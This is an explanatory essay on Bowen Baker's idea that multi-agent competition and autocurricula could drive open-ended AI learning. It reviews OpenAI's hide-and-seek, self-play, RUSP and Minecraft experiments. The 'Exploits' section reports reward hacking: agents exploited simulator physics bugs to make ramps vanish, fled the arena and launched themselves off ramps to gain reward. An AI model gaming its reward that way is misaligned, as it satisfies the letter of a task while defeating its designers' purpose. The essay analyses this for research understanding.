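# Bowen Baker's view of multi-agent competition as a route to open-ended intelligence

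## What Baker proposed, and the work it grew from (to 2018)

Bowen Baker is a research scientist at OpenAI and the first author of a 2019 paper about simulated agents that learn to play hide-and-seek. In interviews about the paper, he described competition as a route to machine intelligence. When competing agents all keep learning, each one's progress gives the others a new problem to solve, so complex behaviour might develop without a designer specifying what the agents should learn. Biologists had described such arms races decades earlier, and Baker's colleagues at OpenAI had tried the idea on simulated wrestlers and footballers before he joined their team.

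Baker (2019), in *Hide_and_seek*, announced the results in a single sentence on 17 September 2019 and explained in the press why he cared about them. In Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence*, he compared the experiment with the history of life, in which organisms competed and evolved together until "you got humans which are kind of the AGI of the natural world". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. He said a similar process in a much more complex simulated world might produce agents that "could solve real tasks for us". He made the same comparison in Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, saying that a new strategy on one side forces the other to adapt, much as "constant competition between organisms" did in human evolution.

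He did not take the analogy far. "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* that November, and he called the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

These remarks contain three claims, which need different evidence. Baker's comments on the pressure to adapt amount to the weakest, that competition can replace hand-written lessons. A stronger claim is that the skills agents learn this way will be useful to people outside the game. Baker hedged this one, with an "if" about scale and a "might" about the outcome. The strongest, that the process can continue without limit, appears mostly in writing. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hide-and-seek paper by Baker and six colleagues, raises the possibility of an "unbounded number of human-relevant skills"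 but concedes that hide-and-seek itself is bounded. On a personal web page, in a description from about 2020, Baker expresses an interest in "environments that allow for unbounded learning", which falls short of a prediction. The first claim could easily be true without the other two, since a program can reach superhuman chess with no human lessons and still be useless for anything except chess.

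### How one agent's progress becomes another's lesson

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it observes. The tasks it trains on limit what it can learn. A designer can arrange tasks in a curriculum, where each one prepares the agent for the next, but someone still has to invent them all.

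Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrated the difficulty with a one-player game in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a manifesto from the AI company DeepMind. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Since the board is the same, all the extra difficulty comes from the other player.

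V(a, b) is the total reward that agent A can expect when it follows policy a and its opponent B follows policy b. A looks for the policy a that maximizes V(a, b), given B's current policy. When B learns and moves to a new policy, b′, the game's physics and scoring stay the same, but A now faces a different function, V(a, b′), whose peak may lie somewhere else. A's old policy loses value, and ordinary reward-seeking pushes A towards a new one, which in turn changes B's task.

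In co-adaptation, each agent's learning changes the conditions under which the others learn. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting chain of challenges an autocurriculum, a curriculum that no one designs. An agent tries new behaviors because its old ones have stopped working, so it needs no separate incentive to seek novelty. They call this "exploration by exploitation". The simplest way to set this up is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is neither far too strong nor far too weak.

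None of this guarantees progress, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If B always plays rock, A's best reply is paper. B's best reply to paper is scissors, and A's best reply to scissors is rock, the move the cycle began with. Each switch improves an agent's result against its current opponent, so both agents keep learning, but neither ends up with a strategy that was missing at the start. Alternatively, both might settle on playing each move a third of the time. Any reply to that mixture earns (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0 on average, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy, and the pressure to learn disappears.

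Cycles also occur in more complex games. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained teams for simulated two-a-side football and ran a million matches among ten of them. Three teams formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Including draws makes those rates higher, but each team also had its own style of play, and none was clearly the best.

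Leibo and colleagues point to two things self-play needs to keep improving instead of cycling through old strategies. The first is memory. An agent that forgets how to beat old strategies allows them to return, so successful self-play systems train against many varied past opponents as well as the latest one. The second is a large number of possible strategies. With only a few, play should approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Go and chess have finite but enormous strategy spaces, and self-play in them has kept producing new ideas. Neither condition is enough alone. A rock-paper-scissors player with perfect memory, for example, stops cycling but then has nothing more to discover.

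The strongest claim requires open-endedness, a term researchers used loosely for years. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) defined it formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, five years after the hide-and-seek paper. Edward Hughes had also worked on the DeepMind manifesto. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of items, such as successive policies, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing items up to t. Novelty means that, for any t and any later item T, some still later item T′ has a larger expected error. Learnability means that the expected error on a given item T shrinks as the observer sees more of the items before it.

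A television showing static fails the test because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, after which nothing is new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Two agents cycling through rock, paper and scissors fail because their play soon stops being novel.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human observers, but they add that such self-play cannot by itself produce science that combines insights from separate fields. They also distinguish systems that stay open-ended for ever from those that do so for a limited time, such as AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on billions of variants of simulated tasks, whose novelty levelled off after about a month. A finite experiment can show that novelty has lasted so far or that it has run out, but it cannot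 show that novelty is "unbounded".

### Arms races before OpenAI

The biological half of the idea comes from Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, whose 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species* supplied the term "arms race", which Leibo and colleagues use for two players who keep driving each other to improve. In computing, Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures in 1994 with a genetic algorithm, a program that copies, varies and selects designs. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* cites both works. Self-play was already in use in the 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, came to rival the best human players after more than a million games against itself, according to Quanta Magazine.

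The DeepMind manifesto, which appeared six months before the hide-and-seek paper, gave these strands a common vocabulary. It addressed what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Researchers were building ever more simulated worlds by hand to make agents cleverer, and this labour had become the bottleneck. They argued that life on Earth had escaped the problem because any species's innovation changes the environment of the others. Early photosynthesisers, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so shaped the conditions for everything that breathes it.

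Yet when they asked whether autocurricula would supply enough variety to solve the problem, they answered "Perhaps not". Autocurricula can cycle, and other animals have lived among competitors for as long as our ancestors did without reaching the moon. They suggested that the missing ingredient was cultural memory, which lets people keep one innovation and build the next on top of it. This seriously qualifies Baker's comparison with human evolution. Every species has faced competition from other organisms, so competition cannot fully explain human intelligence, which he likened to AGI.

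### OpenAI's multi-agent experiments of 2017

Igor Mordatch, a researcher at OpenAI, worked on all three of the projects below. The earliest, Mordatch and Abbeel's *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), involved no competition. It put agents in a flat world with a few landmarks, let them broadcast abstract symbols, and gave every agent the sum of everyone's rewards. According to OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), pairs of agents invented one-word messages for simple tasks, and groups of three strung words together for harder ones.

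The agents' language grew out of their interaction, but the researchers had to keep steering it towards something people could interpret. Agents first drifted into a kind of Morse code, so the researchers put a small penalty on every utterance. Given a large vocabulary, agents used a single word for a whole sentence, so the researchers added a bonus for words already in common use. When agents named landmarks by position ("top-most"), the researchers removed the shared coordinate system.

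OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (June 2017) described environments where agents compete for resources as "stepping stones on the path to AGI", for two reasons. They come with a natural curriculum, because the skill of the competitors sets the difficulty. They also have "no stable equilibrium", so even a very capable agent is always under pressure to improve. The second claim is too strong as a general statement, because rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium, and agents that reach it are under no pressure to improve.

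The post also introduced MADDPG, a method for dealing with a practical difficulty in co-adaptation. In standard "actor-critic" training, an actor chooses actions and learns from a critic's estimates of how much future reward they will bring. When the other agents are learning too, the same action in the same situation can bring a high reward at one point in training and a low one later, so the critic's estimates go wrong. MADDPG gives each agent's critic access to what all the agents observe and do. The critics are needed only in training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. With earlier methods, an agent that received inconsistent messages would often learn to ignore the speaker, who then got no feedback and could not improve.

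The closest forerunner of hide-and-seek was *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, which came out in October 2017 and was written by Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, with Mordatch as the last author. They built four one-against-one games in a physics simulator: a race to opposite goals, a blocker trying to stop a runner, sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The players had either a four-legged "ant" body or a humanoid one with 17 powered joints. A win generally earned +1000 and a loss −1000. In sumo, both wrestlers received −1000 for a draw, which gave them a reason to attack.

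A humanoid that cannot stand will never win a bout by chance, so it cannot learn from competition alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a reward at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, and phased it out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that, they rewarded agents only for the result. The agents learned several moves for which the researchers had written no reward. Humanoid wrestlers learned to hold a stable stance and to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler began charging, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Blockers raised an arm, and runners learned to duck under it. Penalty-takers feinted left and right before kicking.

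They also checked that the agents' skills came from competition. Agents that kept the starter reward throughout training lost clearly to agents whose starter reward had been phased out. Wrestlers that kept it just stood and shuffled towards the centre of the ring, while kickers carried the ball to the goal with their bodies. The choice of training opponent also mattered. Humanoid wrestlers trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of bouts against rivals trained in other ways, while those trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. For the ant, drawing opponents from the whole of training worked best.

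Competition replaced a large part of the designer's work, but the designer still had a lot to do. Besides adding the starter reward, Bansal and colleagues scheduled the variation in the games by hand, because kickers learned nothing when the ball and players started in random places, and learned to score from only one spot when there was no randomness. After long training, agents specialized against their particular opponent and did badly against unfamiliar ones. Training several policies together helped the humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

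The evidence that such skills transfer to other tasks was weaker. Bansal and colleagues took an agent trained in sumo wrestling, removed its opponent and hit it with simulated wind. *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's plain-language account, described ordinary walking agents as falling over immediately in the same test. The figures in Bansal's paper show a smaller difference. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stood for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179; in the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95, with a wide spread. Sumo also mostly teaches an agent to stay upright when shoved, so the result supports some transfer, but between two very similar tasks.

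These games also did not produce a long succession of strategies. One agent charged and the other sidestepped, or one raised an arm and the other ducked, and the published account describes little beyond that. Anyone who wanted to argue for open-ended learning needed a game with room for more strategies.

### Baker's part

Baker is not listed as an author on any of the 2017 papers. He came to OpenAI from MIT, where he had used RL to design image-recognition networks, a task otherwise done by hand. He says he joined OpenAI's robotics team as an intern and then stayed on full time. The Org's directory profile, *Bowen Baker*, dates the full-time job to December 2017. The robotics team trained a policy in simulation, without human demonstrations, to turn objects over in a robotic hand, and the policy worked on the physical hand. After about a year, Baker moved to the multi-agent team to work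 with Mordatch.

The contribution note in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* credits Baker, Mordatch and Bob McGrew with conceiving the hide-and-seek project. McGrew had also worked on the robotic hand. Baker built the first version of the environment and got the first results. Mordatch supervised the project and had left for Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, by the time the paper was published.

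## The hide-and-seek experiment of 2019

The game that Baker's group built differs from children's hide-and-seek mainly in the objects it contains. Two teams of one to three agents share a simulated arena with two movable ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and fixed walls whose layout changes from game to game. Some of the boxes are long. Hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight. All agents can move, turn, drag objects and lock them in place. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

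Each game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The game is zero-sum, apart from a penalty of 10 for any agent that strays too far outside the arena. No agent earns anything for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

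The agents learned by self-play. A single policy controlled every agent on both teams, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory, and it could perceive only what was in front of it and unobstructed. OpenAI trained the agents with the software it had already used for its robotic-hand policy and for OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2. The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method that keeps each change to the policy small. As in MADDPG, the critic received information that the agents lacked, here about the objects and players hidden from them. When the researchers withheld this information, the agents got no further than the third of the six stages described below.

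### Six stages

The agents began by moving at random and soon learned to chase and run away, which was the first stage. After about 25 million games, the hiders started using the preparation time to push boxes into doorways and build forts. Seekers that only knew how to run towards the hiders were now shut out and kept losing points.

The fort also made the ramps more useful to the seekers. Climbing gained a seeker little while the hiders were in the open, but once they were behind a wall, a seeker that happened to push a ramp against it and climb up could see them and earn +1s instead of −1s. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn this.

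The hiders responded within about 10 million games by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move. They already knew how to drag and lock things, which may be why this stage came much faster than the one before. The researchers expected this stage to be the last, since the seekers had lost the only tool that could get them over a wall.

That guess looked right for some 270 million games. Then, at about 380 million, the seekers began moving a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing the ramp and stepping onto the box. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator let it do so while standing on a box and gripping it, so agent and box slid together. The seekers rode boxes up to the forts and dropped in. OpenAI's researchers called this box surfing, and Baker told Thor Benson of Inverse, for *Scientists have created A.I.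 bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that it was probably what had surprised them most. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine puts this sixth and final stage at 458 million games.

The order of the stages supports the idea of an autocurriculum. Seekers had no reason to use ramps until hiders built forts, and no reason to surf on boxes until hiders put the ramps out of reach.

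The pressure to adapt was not enough by itself. In the standard set-up, agents needed 132.3 million games to reach the fourth stage, somewhat more than the rounded figures above. Those games contained about 32 billion steps of play and took 34 hours, at more than a thousand games a second. These runs used a batch size of 64,000, which is the amount of experience used for each update of the policy. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, agents playing the same game under the same competitive pressure never learned to defend against ramps, although OpenAI ran those trials for a fixed number of games and they might have learned eventually. Above 32,000, larger batches saved a great deal of time but hardly changed the number of games needed.

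Training the agents to the last stage in the most complicated arena took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs, according to Synced.

### How much the designers still did

Baker told Benson that the agents had learned complex skills "with very little human supervision". That is a fair description of the reward. Before their wrestlers could fight, Bansal and colleagues had to reward them for standing up. The hide-and-seek agents needed no such starter reward, and nobody showed them a fort or arranged practice sessions with a ramp. The experiment is good evidence for the weakest of the three claims, that competition can replace hand-written lessons.

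But what the agents learned depended heavily on the arena, which people had designed. An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* compares versions of the game with different amounts of random variation in features such as the layout. The most varied version produced all six stages, but as the researchers removed variation, the number fell to as few as two. The number of long boxes also made a large difference, as did the rule about who can unlock what. If seekers could undo the hiders' locks, locking a ramp would achieve nothing and the sequence would lose its fourth step. The team also tried variants in which agents collected food, and in one of them the agents never built a fort that the researchers had expected.

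A later study by one of the paper's co-authors, *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), shows more clearly how fragile the process was. It described the search for conditions that produce interesting skills as "often a time-consuming and laborious process". Working at OpenAI, Kanitscheider and Edwards took a simpler version of hide-and-seek, with a single room in one corner, and enlarged the arena from 6 to 9 metres a side. They also doubled the length of a game to give agents time to cross the arena. Seekers first discover how to use ramps by accident, and such accidents are rarer in a bigger space. With objects placed at random, the seekers learned to use ramps in 60% of training runs, and the hiders learned to defend against this in only 25%.

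Kanitscheider and Edwards then added a teacher, a second RL agent that chose where the boxes and the ramp started. The teacher earned reward when the students' critics were wrong about how a game would turn out, or when two separately trained critics disagreed about it. Either is a sign that the students still have something to learn from that starting position. Wins and losses alone would not have shown this, because in a competitive game a high score may only mean that the opponent is bad. The hiders reached ramp defence in every run when the teacher was rewarded for the critics' errors, and in 89% of runs when it was rewarded for their disagreement.

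Some conditions had as few as eight trials, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 25% and 89% or more is unlikely to be due to chance. Competition gave the agents a reason to learn in every run, but in most runs without a teacher it didn't produce enough of the situations they needed to learn from. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also adds a curriculum to self-play, and tests it in the small hide-and-seek arena, among other environments. This kind of teacher is software, so the first claim still holds in the sense that no person has to write the lessons, but the opponent alone no longer determines them.

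### Whether the skills were useful for anything else

To test the second claim, that skills learned through competition will be useful outside the game, the researchers compared competition with intrinsic motivation, another way of learning without a designed task. Under intrinsic motivation, an agent earns reward for exploring. The count-based form tracks how often the agent has been in each state and gives more reward for states it has rarely visited. A second form, random network distillation, rewards the agent when a network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, which tends to happen when an observation is unfamiliar.

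A count-based agent learns different behavior depending on how researchers define a state. When the researchers counted only the positions of the boxes on the floor, the agents pushed boxes to new places. When the researchers counted everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the count-based agents had so many new states to reach that they interacted with the boxes less and less. The count-based agents moved things around without apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. OpenAI concluded that competition would scale better as simulated worlds grow larger and more complex.

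This is a reasonable inference from a small trend, but the comparison rests largely on how the behaviour looks to a person watching it, and shelters look purposeful to people because people build them. The researchers knew they needed a firmer measure, and they proposed five tests of transfer. In each test, they trained three policies on a new task: one already trained in hide-and-seek, one that had first learned by count-based exploration, and one that started from scratch.

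Three of the tests measured memory and object tracking. In object counting, the agent stays still while boxes slide out of sight to the left and right, and it must report how many went each way. In lock and return, it finds a box, locks it and goes back to where it started. In sequential lock, it must lock several boxes in an order it can discover only by trying. The other two tests measured how well the agent handled objects. In one, called construction from a blueprint, it moves boxes onto marked spots. In the other, it builds a shelter around a cylinder.

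The hide-and-seek policy did slightly better than both comparison policies on lock and return, sequential lock and the blueprint task, and slightly worse than the policy trained by exploration on object counting. On shelter construction, it matched the final performance of the policy trained from scratch but took a little longer to reach it. This last result is the hardest to reconcile with the second claim, because the agents had built shelters in millions of games and gained no advantage from it on this task.

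The researchers thought the agents' skills were "entangled". The network had learned to build a fort as part of playing hide-and-seek, and further training could not easily separate the building skill for use in other tasks. They suspected that the three better results came from the network's general way of representing objects and places, and that the other tasks would have required it to reuse skills. Another result in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* fits this reading. On the two object-handling tests, a policy from the first stage, when agents could only run and chase, transferred about as well as policies from later stages, so tool use was probably not what helped on those tests.

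The team was more confident in the paper's abstract, where they wrote that competition leads to "far more human-relevant skills" than methods such as intrinsic motivation, and mentioned the transfer tests but not their results. The claim about skills describes behaviour inside the arena, where the evidence for it is strongest. OpenAI was franker about the tests in its public announcement, conceding that the earlier training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". It hoped that more varied environments would force agents to use each skill in more contexts, making the skills easier to reuse. The experiment could not test this because it had only one kind of game.

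Baker repeated his own hope for more complex worlds to Benson, adding that agents there might "solve problems we don't yet have solutions for".

### Room to grow

On the third claim, growth without limit, the researchers called hide-and-seek's space of strategies "inherently bounded" and thought the game unlikely to produce more than the six stages. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and spare box, the seekers have nothing left to move. The researchers presented the result as a proof of concept that a richer simulation might extend.

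The long wait before box surfing shows how hard it is to tell when such a process has finished. A team that stopped after 300 million games would have reported four stages and had no reason to expect a fifth. Yet the sequence did end, and the obvious way to restart it is to add new objects or rules. If every few strategies need another round of design, designers again face the labour that Leibo and colleagues called the "problem problem". In Quanta Magazine, Baker suggested instead putting many more agents in the arena, perhaps thousands, though he acknowledged that this would need far more computing power.

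Some outside researchers doubted that the work was much of an advance, even as a proof of concept. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, asked in the same article whether anyone should be surprised "after Dota and StarCraft", two video games in which self-taught agents had already developed new strategies against strong human players. He saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the hide-and-seek work. Mordatch replied that it was hard to imagine a Dota or Go agent "jumping out of the game" to solve real tasks, whereas hide-and-seek gave its players room to grow and make their own tools.

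Jaśkowski was right about the methods, and the paper's abstract describes the algorithms as standard. Mordatch's answer is about the choice of game, and walls, boxes and ramps in a physics simulator do have more in common with the real world than Go stones. But the agents found uses for tools the designers had provided and did not make any of their own. Judged by Mordatch's own standard, the transfer tests showed that the hide-and-seek agents' skills did not carry very far outside the game either. He was cautious about those tests, telling Quanta that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether the knowledge behind it was organized in a humanlike way.

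Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to copy evolution's ability to fit agents to one niche or the ability of people and higher animals to handle unfamiliar situations. The 2019 results mostly show agents fitted to a niche. The seekers needed about 100 million games to learn to use a ramp. What they had learned helped little with a new task before further training, and perhaps little even after it. Baker's caveats about evolution and intelligence in the same article are compatible with this reading, though he did compare a side that learns a skill to an organism with a useful mutation.

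An experiment seven years later came closer to what Toussaint had in mind, by a different method. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from a group called MirroS, describes one-against-one hide-and-seek between agents already pretrained on a vast amount of web data. The agents saw the arena through generated images and moved by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed their mistakes and wrote down advice for the next round. Hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to get over walls by round 10, after at most 50 games. One seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

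The MirroS researchers warn against reading this as a direct measure of efficiency, because their agents started with knowledge of ramps and walls and the 2019 agents started with none. That difference also makes the result relevant to Baker's view. The seeker that moved its ramp was solving a problem on the spot, but most of the knowledge it needed came from data made by people, and it learned through rounds of play how to apply that knowledge in this arena.

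### Exploits

Agents also found strategies that nobody wanted. In early versions of the game, hiders could leave the arena, and some ran away, in rare cases taking a box with them and never stopping. Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* lists two more strategies from OpenAI's videos. In one, hiders exploited errors in the simulated physics to get rid of the ramps. Baker and his co-author Yi Wu explained to Synced that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner, where it passed through the wall and disappeared. In the other, seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a ramp and a wall at the right angle.

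The same learning process produced both these tricks and the celebrated ones. Pushing a ramp out through the wall has the same effect as locking it at the edge of the arena, so both earn the same reward. Box surfing also relied on a quirk of the simulator, since a person standing on a crate cannot drag it across a room by its sides. The researchers counted surfing as a discovery and the vanishing ramps as a bug because of what they wanted from the experiment, a judgement the agents had no access to.

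Wu described the remedy as watching the agents, noticing when something looked odd and then trying to fix the physics. The team introduced the penalty for leaving to deal with the runaway hiders. Dharna, Lu and colleagues include the episode in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their makers had not foreseen. They report that the team had to change both the reward and the environment, and that agents kept finding faults in the physics afterwards. These changes were also design work, and they came after the agents had started to learn, so a designer could not make them all in advance.

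*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* presents the exploits as a flaw to remove through better engineering. The researchers also connected them to earlier work on safety, citing a 2016 survey of AI safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues and a 2018 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues of similar surprises from programs that evolve. Safety researchers now usually call such behaviour reward hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

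## From competing agents to learning from human play (2020 to 2022)

The teams in hide-and-seek were fixed, so agents never had to choose whom to cooperate with. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, studied games in which agents had to work out when to cooperate and with whom. He was the paper's only author, so it is better evidence of his own views than the joint papers before and after it. Two years later he was first author of a paper on agents that had no opponents and began by imitating videos of people.

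### Learning when to cooperate

Baker had a practical reason for leaving zero-sum games. Agents used in the real world will meet selfish people and badly trained programs. If they have trained only with perfect cooperators, they will never have encountered betrayal, and nobody can predict how they will respond to it.

He also extended his argument from evolution by citing the social intelligence hypothesis, which Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It holds that living among allies, rivals and social rules demanded more intelligence than bare survival did. Training agents in a mix of cooperation and competition, Baker wrote, "could be key to creating increasingly intelligent agents". This partly answers the objection of Leibo and colleagues that other animals have also had competitors but never reached the moon, since fewer animals have complicated social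 lives than have competitors. But people are not the only animals with such lives, and the lemurs in Jolly's paper are one example.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. In Baker's version, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator loses 2. Each player earns 2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

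Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. Baker's training games had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted ten rounds on average, and two players who always cooperate can expect 20 points each. A player who defects against a partner who then defects in every later round gets 4 points once and at best nothing afterwards. Cooperation backed by punishment is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but selfish RL agents often fail to find it. Early in training neither agent punishes the other, so each learns that defecting earns more points. Once both always defect, neither has a partner who rewards cooperation.

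Co-adaptation took the hide-and-seek agents through six stages of strategy, but in the prisoner's dilemma it leads selfish learners to mutual defection, where they get stuck. This counts against the claim that competition can replace a hand-designed curriculum.

Baker's remedy, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), was to change the agents' rewards during training. At the start of each game, the program splits the agents into random groups, some with only one member. It then draws random weights that set how much of each agent's reward comes from its own payoff and how much from the payoffs of others in its group. The agents see these weights only with random noise added, and the amount of noise varies from agent to agent, so one may have a fairly accurate picture of how it and a partner share rewards while the partner has only a rough one.

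Suppose an agent puts weight w on its own payoff and 1 − w on its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 to the agent and defecting is worth 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, so defecting is better only if w > 2/3. The threshold is the same if the partner defects, because cooperating is then worth −2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 6w and defecting is worth 0. In a single round, an agent with w = 0.8 does better by defecting (2.8 against 2 if the partner cooperates), and one with w = 0.5 does better by cooperating (2 against 1 if the partner cooperates).

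The weights fall on both sides of the threshold, so an agent meets both cooperators and defectors in training. It can't reliably tell from the noisy weights which kind it is facing, so it has to watch what its partner does and respond. Baker compared this to a team in which only one member knows the task and the others have to follow that member's lead.

He then tested the agents in the ordinary game, with no shared reward and no noise. Selfishly trained agents always defected. RUSP agents cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. They had learned direct reciprocity, treating a partner as the partner treats them. They learned to cooperate sooner when there was more noise in training. Reciprocity never appeared when Baker removed the noise and gave teammates equal shares of the reward, as most multi-agent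 research did. It also depended on training against earlier versions of the policy, just as self-play needs a memory of old strategies to avoid cycling through the same ones.

### Reputations and alliances

Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched, to test for indirect reciprocity, in which an agent treats a stranger according to how the stranger has treated others. He kept one trained agent out of the game until the last round, then paired it with a program it had only observed. The agent defected more often if that program had been defecting. Agents trained only on their own reward, or on shared reward without noise, never learned to do this.

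A harder experiment tested whether an agent remembered a good partner. The agent first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, which then played against a constant defector. After that, the first agent should have cooperated with its old partner and defected against the constant defector. It did favour its old partner, by up to 60% in some training runs, but Baker described its play as far from perfect.

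Baker invented a game called Prisoner's Buddy to test team formation. Each agent picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other gain 2 each. If an agent picks one that doesn't pick it back, it loses 2 and the agent it picked gains 1. Groups of five selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole game.

Oasis, a survival game in a physics simulator, was closer to hide-and-seek. Three agents could attack each other and eat food pellets, but there was only enough food for two. With RUSP, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, a sign that the other two had formed an alliance and were keeping it away from the food. Selfish agents died more often, and their deaths were spread fairly evenly. RUSP still did worse than assigning two agents to a team beforehand, so the agents had not learned to play as well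 as they could have. Training was also slow, taking roughly 3.8 million games per 1,000 iterations.

Baker wrote that RUSP was "not a silver bullet", and he had tried it only with small groups. His results show that agents can learn some basic social skills from each other once the designer has arranged the right mix of motives, but they don't show a long succession of new strategies. Prisoner's Buddy and the prisoner's dilemma have very few moves, and in Oasis Baker was still trying to get agents to form a stable alliance.

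His hopes went much further, and in the paper's closing statement on its wider effects, he hoped that this line of work would let future agents "endlessly learn and complexify from the pressure of social autocurricula". That is the closest he came in his own name to the strongest claim, that the process can continue without limit.

In the same statement, Baker considered training agents on examples of people resolving social dilemmas. He expected this to work in the short term but thought that learning from human data "may have a limit". His evidence was DeepMind's StarCraft program, which played far better after training on human games and self-play than after training on human games alone. The example supports adding self-play to human data, but it is weaker evidence for training without human data, because the stronger program had also learned from people.

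### Minecraft without an opponent

OpenAI's next relevant project again used an automatic curriculum, but without opponents. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained a single agent in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials to make tools that let them gather better materials. Baker was one of twelve authors, all of whom helped build the training environment. Three of the others conceived the project and did the writing, so the paper is weak evidence about his views.

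The agent was told which of 107 items to obtain, from dirt to diamond tools, and had five minutes for each. Many items require others first. An agent that cannot make a wooden pickaxe learns nothing from being asked for iron, and if the program picks items at random, most of the training time goes to requests that are too easy or impossible.

One common solution is to pick tasks on which the agent succeeds some of the time. Kanitscheider and colleagues pointed out that a moderate success rate may have nothing to do with skill. For example, jungle planks are only available in a jungle, so an agent that starts there in 20% of games can succeed in at most 20% of them, even once it has nothing left to learn.

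They measured learning progress instead. For each item, the program keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that responds quickly to recent results and one that lags behind. An item is worth practising if the quick average is 10% and the slow one is 2%, because the gap shows that the agent's performance is changing, but not if both have settled at 20%. The program also gives extra weight to items with low success rates, and about 90% of the practice goes to the top fifth of the list.

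The agent learned 17 of the 107 items when they were requested at random, with an item counted as learned if the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time on request. A small reward for collecting any item on the list, even one that wasn't requested, raised the total to 43. Restricting this bonus to items the agent had not yet mastered raised the total to about 70, and adding the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82, including a few diamond items.

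The curriculum also had to prevent forgetting. One version counted only improvements in success. When the agent got better at finding saplings, the program sent it to the surface more often, which improved its other surface skills and led to still more practice there, while its mining skills decayed. Counting declines as well stopped these cycles, because the program returned to a skill as soon as the agent began to lose it.

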